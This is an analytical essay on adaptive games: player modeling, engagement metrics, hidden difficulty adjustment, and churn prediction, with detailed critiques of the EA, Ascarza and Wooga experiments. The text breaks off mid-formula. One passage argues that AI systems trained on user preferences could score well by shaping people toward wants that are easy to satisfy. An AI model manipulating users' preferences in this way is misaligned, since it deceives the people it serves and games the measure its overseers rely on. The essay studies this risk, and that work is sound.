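# How adaptive games change what players want, and what this means for AI built to satisfy user preferences

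## Player models and the difference between serving a want and changing it

Adaptive games are video games that change in response to information about the person playing them. A game may get easier for a player who keeps losing, choose her opponents, time her rewards, or show her a discount that other players never see. Many commercial games do this automatically, usually to keep people playing or to get them to pay. Sometimes players then play more because the game has become better at giving them what they want. But play would also rise if the game exploited a weakness or gave players a want they did not have before. The difference matters for AI systems too, since developers train chat models partly on what users approve of.

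### Player models and the loop around them

Adaptation of this kind depends on a player model, a computed description of a player, built from play data, that predicts what the player will do or feel. *Player Modeling*, a survey by Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, distinguishes this from a player profile, which holds facts that stay fixed during play, such as age or personality. A model can use the profile, but its main input is behavior, such as how long a player spends on a task, how well she does, or which weapon she picks in a shooter. Laboratory studies also use heart rate, skin conductance, posture and facial expression, but the sensors are too intrusive for most commercial games. The model also needs context, because skin conductance rises with both frustration and excitement, so the same reading can mean frustration after a death and excitement after a finished level. The output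 may be a category of player, a number such as the chance of quitting this week, or a ranking of two levels by how much the player would enjoy them.

The software observes play, uses a model to predict something about the player, adjusts the game, and observes again. Predicting well and adjusting well are separate achievements. A correct prediction that a player will quit tonight does not establish which change would keep her playing, let alone whether she would be glad of it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both validated player modeling and sustained adaptation during play among the less established parts of the field.

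A wrong guess about what a player wants can also produce behavior that seems to confirm it. Zhu and Ontañón (2020), in *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization*, retell one player's account of *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*, a horror game that adapts to behavior. When he got lost in one area, the software treated his wandering as a choice to stay there and gave him more of the related content. Any time he then spent on that content would have looked like confirmation. Yannakakis and colleagues make the more general point that a player who barely touches the controls may be absorbed in thought, or bored and busy with something else. Play data are only indirect evidence of experience, and they support better guesses about populations than about any one person.

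### What a free-to-play company counts

Much of the evidence on adaptive games comes from free-to-play games, which cost nothing to start and earn money from advertising and in-game purchases. Because this income depends on players coming back, companies track engagement, retention and churn as well as revenue. Engagement is measured use of the game, such as rounds, minutes or days played. Retention is the share of players who play again within a set period. Churn is when a player stops playing for a set period, which may be eight hours in one study and thirty days in another.

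These do not measure enjoyment. The word "engagement" can be confusing because researchers on emotion in games also use it for a state of mind. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025) treats it as subjective, and better captured by comparing moments of play than by an absolute score. A company's server can record every player's logins and purchases at almost no cost, but it cannot record that state of mind. To find out whether people enjoyed themselves, the company has to interrupt them and ask.

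*Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025), a practical guide for game companies, lists user satisfaction among the things worth measuring and describes small tests before launch in which players and experts say whether a game is fun. After launch, the emphasis shifts to randomized experiments that measure quantitative outcomes in large numbers of players. Runge's case for caring about enjoyment is partly commercial, since he assumes that lasting engagement comes most reliably from players' own motivation. He also warns against systems that foster addictive behavior or trick people into overspending. Yet when a game's players seldom visit the shop, the guide advises companies to "create monetization need and desire", among other things. So at least some people in the industry see creating wants as an ordinary part of the job, though this doesn't show that they succeed.

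### Five explanations for one rise in play

Petra, an invented player, has a free tile-matching game on her phone. An update fits the boards to each player's skill and offers a few extra moves to people who have just run out. Over the next month, average daily play among active players rises from 20 minutes to 35, and Petra now plays 35 minutes a day.

Perhaps nothing has happened to her wants at all. She always liked a puzzle that takes some effort and then comes out, the old boards were too hard for her, and she used to put the phone down in annoyance after 20 minutes. The update serves a want she brought with her. (The best-known adjustment of this kind, making a game easier or harder for a particular player during use, goes by the name dynamic difficulty adjustment.)

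Or her taste is the same as it was in the spring, and she has learned more about what the game offers. The update showed her a timed mode she had never opened, and it turned out to be just what she likes.

Temptation is a less flattering possibility. At eleven at night she is one move short when the offer appears, and she takes it, then the next one. In the morning she rather regrets the late night, and she wants to play no more or less than she did before the update. Without the offer, the extra minutes would disappear.

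Petra may also have played 35 minutes a day all along. Suppose half the players used to play for 35 minutes a day and the other half for 5, for an average of 20. If the update annoys the light players and they all leave, the average rises to 35 even though nobody has changed how long they play. This is called selection, a change in who is being observed that looks like a change in the people themselves.

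The last explanation is a shaped want, which is a want that a person would not have, or would have less strongly, if the system had not acted on them. In this version, Petra thinks about the boards while she is at work, feels restless on a day without them, and has installed two similar games. None of this would have happened without the update.

These explanations are hard to separate cleanly. If Petra comes to like hard puzzles after two months of puzzles pitched at the right level, it is debatable whether she discovered that taste or acquired it, and a temptation repeated every night may become a habit. Several explanations can be true at once, for different players or even for the same one. Calling a want "shaped" is not a criticism, since a good chess teacher shapes wants too. The definition requires a comparison with what Petra would have wanted otherwise, and we can't make that comparison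 from her log alone.

### Reading wants from choices

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. The method is appealing because people misremember and flatter themselves when asked what they want, whereas choosing means giving something up, if only time. A developer who treats increased play as proof that players are satisfied is relying on revealed preference.

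How well a game can infer a player's style depends on the options it offers. Zhu and Ontañón describe *Avian*, an educational game about bird watching that they hoped would reveal each player's style. Most players took actions belonging to a single style, but those were the actions that won the game, and most of the content was there too, so the results mostly reflected the game's reward structure. After the team added more space for explorers and an online gallery for sociable players, the spread of styles became more even.

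Behavior over time is harder to interpret. People who played yesterday are more likely to play today, which could be because playing builds a habit or because some people like the game more than others. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981), a study of employment, uses the term true state dependence for cases where the experience itself changes later behavior, as a habit does. When past behavior only reflects lasting differences between people, it calls the pattern spurious state dependence.

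He explains the difference by imagining that each person has an urn of red and black balls. Drawing a red ball means the event happens, which here would be playing that day. In one version, the urns differ from person to person but never change. In another, all the urns start out identical, and each red ball drawn adds more red balls to that person's urn. People's past draws predict their future draws in both versions, but they change the odds of future draws only in the second.

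Playing a game one day can appear to double the chance of playing the next, even when it has no effect. Suppose half of all players have an 80 percent chance of opening the game on any day, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and these odds never change. Of those who played yesterday, 68 percent will play today, compared with 32 percent of those who did not.

The remedy is to follow the same people over time and give each of them a separate baseline. In a simple version of Heckman's model,

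$$d(i,t) = \phi(i) + \delta \sum_{t' < t} d(i,t') + U(i,t)$$

where $d(i,t)$ is 1 if person $i$ does the thing in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi(i)$ is that person's own baseline, $\delta$ is the effect of each past occasion, and $U(i,t)$ is chance. An analyst who uses one common baseline for everybody pushes the differences between people into the error term. Keen people have both a high error and a long history, so the estimate of $\delta$ comes out too high. For married women past their childbearing years, Heckman found that past work did raise the chance of later work even with careful controls, and that careless controls exaggerated the effect dramatically.

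Separate baselines leave at least two problems. The first is that behavior can change for reasons unrelated to the game, as in another of Heckman's urn schemes, where the contents drift at random whatever anyone draws. Petra might start a job with a long train ride and play more for a year without the game causing any of the increase. The second is that the record may start too late. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) studied shopping records that open partway through each household's history. They found that popular shortcuts for handling the missing part can bias the estimated habit effect by a factor of 2 to 2.5. A game's log has a milder form of this problem because it starts when Petra installs the game, long after she started playing games.

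Still, the habit effect is sometimes real. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied why shoppers keep buying the brand of packaged goods they bought last time. The pattern remained after they flexibly controlled for differences in taste. Of the three causes they compared, the data fitted loyalty, a change in preference brought about by past purchases or use, but not search costs or learning about the products. This is decent evidence that ordinary consumption can change what people want. It doesn't show whether an adaptive system adds to this change, because a game that never adapts can also form habits. Attributing a change to adaptation requires a comparison with similar players who went without it, preferably chosen at random.

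### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect record of a player's choices would leave out how much pleasure they brought. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that the pull toward a reward and the pleasure of having it depend on different brain processes. They call the pleasure liking and the pull "wanting," with quotation marks because the pull can operate without conscious desire.

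The idea arose when experiments contradicted what most researchers then believed, that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* how rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in key brain regions never sought food again, yet still made normal facial expressions of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them like it more. The most telling human evidence Robinson and Berridge cite comes from a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

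Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction, in which repeated drug use sensitizes the "wanting" system of vulnerable people for months or years without changing liking. Some researchers instead think addicts mainly seek relief from withdrawal and distress, others stress automatic habits, and a few deny that addiction is compulsive at all. The evidence that wanting and liking are separate is stronger than the evidence that their separation is the main cause of addiction, though the claim that the field now agrees on dopamine's role comes from Robinson and Berridge themselves. Rats are also drawn more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time, which is relevant to games that give rewards by chance, including through loot boxes (purchases or prizes with random contents).

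It is uncertain how far the theory applies to gaming. Robinson and Berridge designed it for drugs and extend it with some caution to gambling, binge eating and compulsive sexual behavior. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 749 people that covered fourteen substances and activities, including gaming. Respondents imagined themselves just before, during and after an activity they felt they had overdone. They rated how good they would feel, as a measure of liking, and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop, as a measure of wanting. Heavier use was associated with more wanting at every stage (standardized coefficients of 0.23 before, 0.18 during and 0.48 after) and with very slightly less liking before and during.

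The pattern fits the theory, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show that anyone's wanting grew. The largest coefficient is the least convincing because it comes from a question about holding off for the next 24 hours, which is bound to be harder for someone who does the activity daily. The analysis also pooled all fourteen activities, so it cannot isolate gaming. Evidence specific to gaming is thin. *From game engagement to craving responses* cites research in which people with an obsessive passion for gaming enjoyed it less, and *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* notes reports of craving in gaming disorder, although the standard diagnostic manuals do not use craving as a criterion for behavioral addictions.

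### Four tests

One test is whether the want persists after the feature is removed. If Petra's play drops back the day the extra moves disappear, temptation is the more likely explanation. The timing of the test matters because players get excited about anything new. Runge warns that early engagement can therefore be badly misleading, and suggests keeping a small group of players without the feature for longer. Even if the want persists, that doesn't prove the game shaped it, since things Petra has learned persist too.

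Her two new puzzle apps would be evidence that the want transfers to other settings if she installed them after the update. People with a strong taste for puzzles own many puzzle apps anyway, so a correlation across players is weak evidence unless the order of events is also known.

A person endorses a want if they still approve of it on reflection, knowing how it arose. Play data cannot show whether they do. Endorsement bears on whether anyone should mind if a system shaped the want, but it does not reveal whether one did.

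Another test is whether wanting grows without liking. If Petra feels a stronger pull to play each month but gets no more pleasure from it, her increased play is poor evidence that the game is serving her better. Even if her pleasure does grow, the game may still have shaped what she wants, because people can thoroughly enjoy satisfying a want that was shaped.

The typical results for Petra would be these:

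| Explanation | Feature removed | Other settings | Endorsed | Wanting and liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing want better served | Play falls; the want remains | The want was there already | Usually | More enjoyment along with more play |
| Learning | Interest stays | Follows whatever she discovered | Usually | Liking high from the first tries |
| Temptation | Play falls; nothing remains | Little or none | Seldom | A pull in the moment, little added pleasure |
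| Selection | Her play stays the same | No change | No new want to judge | No change |
| Shaped want | The want lasts, at least for a while | May spread | Sometimes | Wanting rises; liking may or may not |

The same ambiguity affects any AI system with a preference target, which is a goal defined by what the system's users prefer, choose or approve. Such a goal makes most sense if the preferences exist before the system acts to meet them. If the system's actions shape the preferences, it can also score well by moving people toward wants that are easy to satisfy, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did that or met the wants people already had.

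## A puzzle game made easier for players about to quit

Dynamic difficulty adjustment began as a way to keep players comfortable. A game that is much too hard makes people anxious or frustrated, and one that is much too easy bores them, so any single difficulty setting will be wrong for some players. The usual theory behind adjustment comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who used "flow" to mean the absorbed enjoyment people feel when a task stretches their skill without exceeding it. Hamlet, a well-known early system that Hunicke described in 2005, ran on the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*. It predicted when a player was about to run short of supplies and changed the game to prevent that.

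Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024), in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, call the field's reliance on flow theory unhealthy. But the aim based on flow theory at least referred to how the player felt, unlike the aim of a system that a team at the game publisher Electronic Arts described in 2017.

### Maximizing expected play

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) criticized earlier systems as short-sighted. Those systems made the game easier when a player seemed frustrated, but their designers had no principled way to decide how much easier it should be for the best long-term result. The Electronic Arts system had a single goal across the whole game, to maximize the number of rounds a person would play before quitting or finishing.

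It treats progress as a graph. Each point is a level and an attempt, such as the third attempt at level 12. From there a player can win and move to the first attempt at the next level, lose and try again, or quit, which the team defined as seven days without play. Let $w_{k,t}$ be the chance of winning level $k$ on attempt $t$, and let $c^W_{k,t}$ and $c^L_{k,t}$ be the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. The expected number of rounds from that point on is

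$$R_{k,t} = 1 + w_{k,t}(1-c^W_{k,t})\,R_{k+1,1} + (1-w_{k,t})(1-c^L_{k,t})\,R_{k,t+1}$$

The 1 counts the current round, the second term is the play that follows a win, and the third is the play that follows a loss. (The published equation has $R_{k+1,t}$ in the second term, apparently an error, since a win leads to the first attempt at the next level.) Finishing the game has a value of zero because nothing is left to play. The team cut the calculation off at the thirtieth attempt and gave that point a value of 1. The software can work backward from the end of the game, choosing at each point the win rate that makes $R$ largest within the range the level allows.

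In a simplified example, a game has two levels, and the software can set the chance of winning anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Five percent of players quit after a win and 25 percent after a loss, and the count stops at the second attempt instead of the thirtieth to keep the sums short. At level 2, a win ends the game, while a loss leads to 0.75 more rounds on average. The win rate that produces the most rounds is therefore the lowest, 20 percent, and players who reach level 2 play an average of 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.6 rounds there. At level 1, a win leads to 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52 more rounds and a loss to 0.75, so the best win rate is 80 percent, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 1.52 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 2.37 rounds. Making both levels easy would give 2.02, and making both hard would give 1.90.

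The best plan in this example is to let the player win early and then slow her down at the end. Xue and colleagues count this as an advantage of their measure, since a system that maximizes rounds has no reason to rush people to the finish. But under this measure, the system makes a level easier or harder depending only on whether a win or a loss leads to more play. What players like affects the calculation only through the quitting rates. The team estimated those rates from earlier players at the same level and attempt, and assumed that the win rate does not affect them, so their model leaves out players who want to play more as they win.

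Electronic Arts tried the system in a mobile "match-three" game, in which players swap neighboring pieces to line up three or more of the same color. Each round started from one of a hundred arrangements of the board. At one level, players won 75 percent of the time with the easiest arrangement and 15 percent with the hardest, so the software could control difficulty by picking the arrangement. The team wanted a method that players would not notice, because a visibly easier goal would make winning feel like less of an accomplishment. A later Electronic Arts patent, *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2022), also covers adjusting gameplay based on predicted play time, in ways that users may be unable to detect.

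The group whose difficulty was adjusted played 4.4 to 7.9 percent more rounds a day and spent 4.4 to 9.0 percent more minutes playing than a control group given random boards, depending on the phase of the test and the type of phone. Revenue did not differ significantly. Xue and colleagues suspect this is because the system mostly kept players who were close to quitting and seldom spent money anyway. The figures are daily totals for each group, so it is unclear whether individual players played more or fewer of them quit.

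### Players whose engagement changes

The Electronic Arts model gives all players on the same attempt at the same level the same chance of quitting. In *Level Up*, Huang, Jasin and Manchanda (2019) instead supposed that each player is in a low, medium or high state of engagement at any time. The state can't be observed directly, so they used a statistical tool called a hidden Markov model to infer it from how a person plays and to estimate how likely she is to move from one state to another. They fitted the model to 29 months of records from 1,309 players, covering more than 700,000 rounds, and used it to match players to the rounds most likely to keep them playing. They estimate that this matching increases the volume and frequency of play by 4 to 8 percent.

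Making the game easier was not always the way to keep players engaged. According to Neuroscience News' *New research analyzes video game player engagement*, challenge had a positive effect on players in the low and medium engagement states and a negative effect on those in the high state. Most players were in the medium state, and University of Michigan's *What video gamers can teach us about customer engagement* describes them as responding strongly to both achievement and challenge. *Flow of the Game*, a similar analysis of a mobile game, also links a greater sense of challenge to movement into higher states, with diminishing returns. Variation in challenge also helped.

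The engagement states are statistical categories inferred from play, so a move from low to high may not mean that a player has come to want the game more. She may have a free week or have reached a better part of the game. Both studies also rely on records of ordinary play, with no randomly chosen comparison group.

### The field experiment

*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyzes a randomized experiment that a company ran in a free-to-play puzzle game resembling *Candy Crush Saga*. Players go through the levels in order, and each level has a fixed goal and a limit on moves or time. Players who fail a level lose one of five lives, and the game restores one life every half hour. After level 40 and every 20 levels after that, players reach a "gate," where they can either wait five days or pay coins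 worth about a dollar to continue at once. They can also spend coins on lives and on "extras," which make a level easier to pass. Everyone starts with 70 free coins and can buy more with real money. Fewer than half of new players return the day after installing the game, and only 9 percent play on the 28th day.

The company wanted to lose fewer of its experienced players, meaning those past level 20. Its player model used only the number of rounds a person had played in the last seven days. Anyone with fewer than 20 rounds counted as at risk of leaving and became eligible for easier boards. The levels and their goals stayed the same, but neighboring tiles were more likely to match in color, and special pieces that clear several tiles at once appeared more often. For players just under the threshold, the chance of neighboring colors matching rose by 20 percent and the chance of a special piece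 by 10 percent. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100 and 45 percent. The software recalculated the difficulty every midnight, so a player who came back and played a lot would soon return to normal boards.

About 330,000 players qualified during the experiment, which ran from June 11 to August 3, and between them they played 79 million rounds. Random assignment put 139,136 of them in the easing group and left 190,863 on normal boards, according to the working paper by Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023). The cleanest comparison is the first day, before the players' own behavior could change the difficulty they received:

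| Outcome | Normal boards | Effect of easing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | +14.1 points |
| Rounds played that day | 5.57 | +1.25 |
| New levels passed that day | 0.78 | +0.75 |
| Started another round within ten minutes, with lives left | 81.8% | +2.1 points |
| Played the next day | 29.5% | +2.7 points |
| Played within 7 days | 64.3% | +2.5 points |
| Played within 14 days | 74.3% | +2.0 points |

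Players given the easier game played more partly because they lost less often and so took longer to run out of lives. But they were also more willing to start another round when they had lives left, so losing less often can't explain all of the extra play.

Over the next 30 days, players in the easing group were active on about one more day than the others and played ten more rounds. They reached level 44 on average, compared with 42 for the others. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that engagement rose by roughly 20 percent overall. A round takes about two minutes, so the ten extra rounds add up to about twenty minutes a month. The percentage is large partly because these people were playing very little.

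Selection cannot explain the increase, because the 30-day totals include everyone in each group, and players who quit add nothing after they leave. If making the boards easier had only driven away light players, as in the example of Petra's game, the total would have fallen. So we can safely conclude that easier boards caused more play, and the question is why they did.

Ascarza and colleagues think the reason is that players want to make progress. As a measure of this desire, they used how quickly people had got through the first 20 levels, which the game did not adjust for anyone. For players one standard deviation above average on this measure, the effects on play and retention were 15 to 17 percent larger, and the effects on spending were 40 to 60 percent larger. Players who had been stuck on a level for many rounds also increased their play more than average. This fits the idea that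 making the game easier removed an obstacle to something people already wanted. It doesn't prove it, since people may get through early levels quickly because they are skilled or have spare time. Players who already like progress might also be the ones whose taste for it is easiest to strengthen.

### Paying at the gate

The company expected easier boards to cost it money, because people often pay when they are stuck. Players given easier boards were indeed less likely to use an extra in any given round, with the chance falling from 2.29 percent to 2.04 percent on the first day. But even on that day they spent more in total, because they played more rounds. By a rough estimate based on typical industry prices, they each brought in an extra seven or eight cents over 30 days. About four-fifths of that came from purchases, and the total adds up in a game with millions of players.

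Eased players spent more at the gates, even though the gates still cost the same and still imposed a five-day wait. While at a gate, players on normal boards paid real money in 0.105 percent of their rounds. The figure for eased players was 0.019 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 18 percent. Payments in coins were also 0.082 points higher, up from 0.548 percent. Easing the boards thus reduced spending on the boards themselves but increased it at the gates. Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the progress players had made enticed them to pay for more.

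If they are right, this is the closest the experiment comes to showing a game shaping what players want. Suppose Petra's game also has gates, and she reaches level 40 after an unusually good evening. She now wants to see level 41 more than she would have after a bad evening, and she pays a dollar for it. Records of ordinary play fit this explanation, since players who paid at a gate had passed more levels that day than players who didn't.

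However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because payments at gates are rare. The first-day data contain 652,574 rounds by players at a gate. If about half of those rounds belonged to the easing group, the difference in real-money payments is about sixty. The result is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.025).

A bigger problem is that the comparison includes only players who were at a gate, and who got there was not randomly assigned. Easing got some players to level 40 who would otherwise have been stuck at level 37. Spending in this game peaks right after players clear a gate level, which suggests that players who have just reached a gate are more likely to pay than those who reached it last week and decided not to. If easing increases the share of new arrivals, the payment rate goes up even if nobody wants the next level any more than before.

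Ascarza and colleagues recognized that the players in their round-by-round comparisons might differ, and the appendix to their 2023 working paper includes two checks. One uses only the first five rounds each person played. The gate effect is larger in this sample, with real-money payments rising by 0.066 percentage points from 0.163 percent. But this check mainly addresses the problem that easier boards led some people to play longer. Easing could still have changed which players were at a gate during those five rounds.

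The other check uses all the rounds and adjusts for what the researchers knew about each player beforehand, including skill, past spending and distance from the next gate. After this adjustment the gate effect disappears, with the estimate for real money falling from 0.019 points to 0.001 (p = 0.93) and the estimate for coins becoming slightly negative. The working paper describes the adjusted results as consistent with the main ones, which is true for extras but not for gates. A difference between the groups may help to explain this. Another appendix table shows that, despite the random assignment, players in the easing group started slightly closer to the next gate, at 6.2 levels away on average compared with 6.5. That hardly matters for total play, but it could matter for a comparison of people at gates. The finding therefore isn't good evidence that progress makes people want more progress,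 but it is a good reason to run another experiment, preferably one that randomizes what happens to people once they reach a gate.

Even a solid gate effect would have other possible explanations. Eased players had spent fewer coins on extras, so they might have had more left when they reached a gate, although this would not explain the payments in real money. They may also have been tempted, because the offer comes just after a win and the alternative is a five-day wait. Or the dollar may have looked like a better deal to them. A player who has been winning can expect it to open up a string of new levels, while one who has been losing would expect to lose again at level 41. In that case, easing changed players' estimates of their own chances without changing what they wanted.

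### Hidden help and confidence

There is some evidence that adjusting a game's difficulty changes how players estimate their chances of success. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence* (Constant and Levieux, 2019), players tried three games that tested logic, movement and perception, and bet on whether they would succeed. The bets measured how likely they thought they were to succeed. In one condition the difficulty was random, and in the other an algorithm adapted it to the player. Adaptation led to high overconfidence.

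People misjudge difficulty even when no algorithm adjusts it. *From Objective to Subjective Difficulty Evaluation in Video Games* (Constant, Levieux and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study that also used bets, found that players strongly underestimated high levels of difficulty, whatever their gender, gaming habits or attitude to risk. This is why the random-difficulty condition matters in the later experiment. Constant and Levieux suggest that adjusted games may be pleasant to play partly because they boost players' confidence.

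Confidence can also affect how long people play. *A Dynamic Model of Player Level-Progression Decisions in Online Gaming* describes players who look ahead at each level to decide whether to continue or quit, and who learn from experience how efficiently they score. If people decide like this, a run of easy boards could keep them playing by making them overestimate their skill, with no change in their tastes. This would be like the "learning" explanation for Petra's extra play, except that what she learned would be false. Ascarza and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unknown how much of the extra play in their experiment came from overconfidence.

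Secrecy makes it hard to say whether players would endorse the result. Petra cannot approve of her new enthusiasm "knowing how it arose" if she thinks it arose because she got better at the game. Many players might not care, but Xue and colleagues hid their adjustments because they thought visible ones would spoil the sense of accomplishment, which implies that some people would value their wins less if they knew about the help. In two studies by Smeddinck and colleagues (2016), most players said they preferred to choose the difficulty themselves. A commercial game could offer that choice and at least have the player's consent, though this might weaken the effect.

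### Whether players enjoyed it more

A summary by Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, calls the experiment a "win-win" and credits easier boards with increasing players' enjoyment. That may be true, but nobody asked the players whether they enjoyed the game more. Ascarza and colleagues take low play as a sign of low enjoyment when they discuss why easing works. On that assumption, the increase in play means that enjoyment rose too, but the assumption needs testing. Some of the people who played fewer than 20 rounds in a week may have liked the game but been busy.

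Smaller studies have asked players how they felt, with mixed results. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, adjusted the time players had according to how well they were doing, and those players found the game more immersive. Robb and Zhang (2022) tested 221 people and found that adjustment improved their performance but not their enjoyment or flow. Smeddinck and colleagues found that automatic adjustment made no notable difference to the overall experience. Making a game easier might even reduce enjoyment, since participants in Klarkowski, Johnson and Wyeth (2016) enjoyed a game that was too hard for them more than one that was too easy. Ascarza and colleagues expect that too much easing could backfire with people who want a challenge.

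*Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a system that also tries to stop people from quitting. The system tracks how much time a player spends on the game. If that time keeps falling during a single challenge, the system makes the challenge easier, on the assumption that it is too hard. If it keeps falling from one challenge to the next, the system makes the game harder, on the assumption that the player is bored. A hundred volunteers played prototypes in seven genres over six weeks, with two weeks each for the full system, a simpler version and no adjustment. Play time and questionnaire scores were both highest with the full system.

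The questionnaire measures immersion, presence, flow and absorption, which are closer to enjoyment than the number of rounds played. But a person can be absorbed in a game and still wish she had stopped an hour ago. The statistical tests also appear to compare averages for the seven genres rather than scores for the hundred individuals, so we can learn little from them about how many people felt better. Mi and Gao, too, recommend keeping the adjustment hidden.

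The field experiment still passes none of the four tests for telling a shaped want from the alternatives. The researchers had no measure of liking to compare with the extra play, and they did not ask players whether they endorsed the extra play. They followed people in only one game, so they could not see whether a stronger taste for progress carried over to other games.

The experiment comes closest to testing whether the effect persists. Players given easy boards were still somewhat more likely to have returned after two weeks, but many of them could get more easy boards during that time. The midnight rule returned some of them to normal boards, but only those who had started playing a lot, so they are a poor comparison for other players. A proper test would restore normal difficulty for a randomly chosen half of the players given easy boards.

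Ascarza and colleagues suggest research along these lines, asking whether players would then behave as if they had never had easy boards, or whether the easing would have kept them from developing their skills. The second possibility would complicate the test, because a player with less practice may lose more often and quit sooner. She could then play less than she used to, even if she now wanted the game more.

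## Predicting who will quit and choosing opponents to keep them playing

The puzzle company identified players at risk of leaving using only the number of rounds they had played that week. Other companies train a statistical model to predict churn, meaning which players will quit, from any data the game records. According to Tampere University's summary of one churn study, developers who sell a game outright have less reason to predict churn because they earn the same whether or not the buyer finishes the game.

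### Building a churn model

People quit a free game by not opening it again, so the company first has to decide how long a player must be away to count as having quit. If the window is short, it will wrongly count people who are on holiday, but if it waits longer to be right more often, it may find out too late to do anything.

A fixed window also treats people with different habits alike. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017), a review with a co-author from Electronic Arts, recommends dividing the time since a customer's last transaction by their usual gap between transactions, and treating a ratio above one as a warning sign. If Petra plays every day and has been away for six days, her ratio is 6. Her brother plays only on Saturdays, so after the same six days his ratio is 6/7 and he probably hasn't quit.

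Next, the company picks a past date, describes each player using only what it knew by then, and checks who became inactive afterwards. The items in each description are called features. Hadiji, Sifa and colleagues (2014) used features that almost any game can supply, such as total playtime, session length and the time between sessions, and predicted churn accurately in five free-to-play games. *Rapid Prediction of Player Retention in Free-to-Play Mobile Games* (2016) covers predictions from a player's first session, first day and first week.

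A classifier then learns from these past cases how to turn a player's features into a probability of quitting. It might be a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, or a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions.

The company still has to choose a threshold, the probability above which it will act. Suppose 50 of 1,000 players are about to quit, and at a certain threshold the model flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 who were going to stay. About 70 percent of the flagged players weren't leaving. A higher threshold would flag fewer players who were going to stay, but it would also miss more quitters. Which error is worse depends on what the company plans to do to the players it flags.

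Finally, the company has to intervene, such as by sending a gift or making the game easier, and compare the results with a randomly chosen group that it leaves alone. Without that group, it could mistake the effect of less loyal players leaving for the effect of its intervention. In an example from Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, a company's overall retention rate rises from 45 percent to about 70 percent over five years only because the less loyal customers leave.

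### Free coins for big spenders

Runge, Gao and colleagues took all of these steps at Wooga, a game company in Berlin, and reported the results in *Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games* (2014). Runge later worked on the easier-boards experiment. The team studied *Diamond Dash*, a fast arcade puzzle, and *Monster World*, a farming game that requires more commitment. A summary on Game Developer gives most of the figures. The study included only players who were in the top tenth by spending over the past 30 days and had played within the past 14. Players counted as churned if they didn't log in for the next 14 days. In *Diamond Dash*, 17 percent of these players churned, compared with about 4.5 percent in *Monster World*.

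The best predictors of quitting in *Monster World* were recent logins, the player's level and how much she held of two in-game currencies. In *Diamond Dash* they included rounds played, the player's accuracy, invitations sent to friends and the time since the last purchase. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.93 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen quitter a higher risk than a randomly chosen stayer. Random guessing would score 0.5.

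To find out whether predicting who would quit was useful, the team ran a month-long randomized test in *Monster World*. One group of big spenders received an offer of free in-game currency after 14 days of inactivity. A second group got the same offer after 14 days, and its members also got it if the model predicted they would quit within the next week. The last group got nothing. In an account for GameAnalytics, which makes tracking software for games, Runge valued the gift at about ten dollars.

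| Group | Churn rate at the start | Churn rate at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift after quitting | 7.8% | 11.1% | 3.3 points |
| Gift before or after quitting | 8.4% | 11.4% | 3.0 points |
| No gift | 6.8% | 10.3% | 3.5 points |

Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which got nothing, in final churn rate (p = 0.57 and p = 0.41) or revenue. Churn rose in all three groups, so without the control group Wooga might have concluded that free coins drive players away.

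The *Game Developer* summary suggests that the result could be read as a 30 percent reduction in new churn, because churn grew by 52 percent of its starting value in the control group and by only 36 percent in the group with predictions. But most of that difference comes from the groups' different starting points, and the writer's company sells churn predictions. Still, if only about 6,500 players took part, as the summary estimates, the test could easily have missed a real improvement of one percentage point.

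People responded to the message offering coins, especially while they were still playing, but they went on to quit at about the same rate as everyone else. About 18 percent of the Facebook notifications in the prediction group led to a claimed gift, compared with 4 percent in the group that heard from Wooga only after quitting. For emails, the figures were 11 and 2 percent.

Runge concluded that gifts cannot keep players who are done with a game. That's plausible for this gift. If someone is tired of running a farm, money to spend on it gives her little reason to stay, and ten dollars is not much to someone already among the biggest spenders. He thought it more promising to steer such players to another of the company's games, or to adapt the gameplay long before they wanted to leave.

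### Likely to leave or possible to persuade

A churn model ranks people by how likely they are to quit, and the company then assumes that those at the top of the list are the ones worth contacting. The Wooga test calls this assumption into question. Ascarza (2018) tested the assumption in *Retention Futility* and found it unreliable.

What the company needs to know is how much its offer would change a person's chance of leaving. For a customer with features $x$, this is

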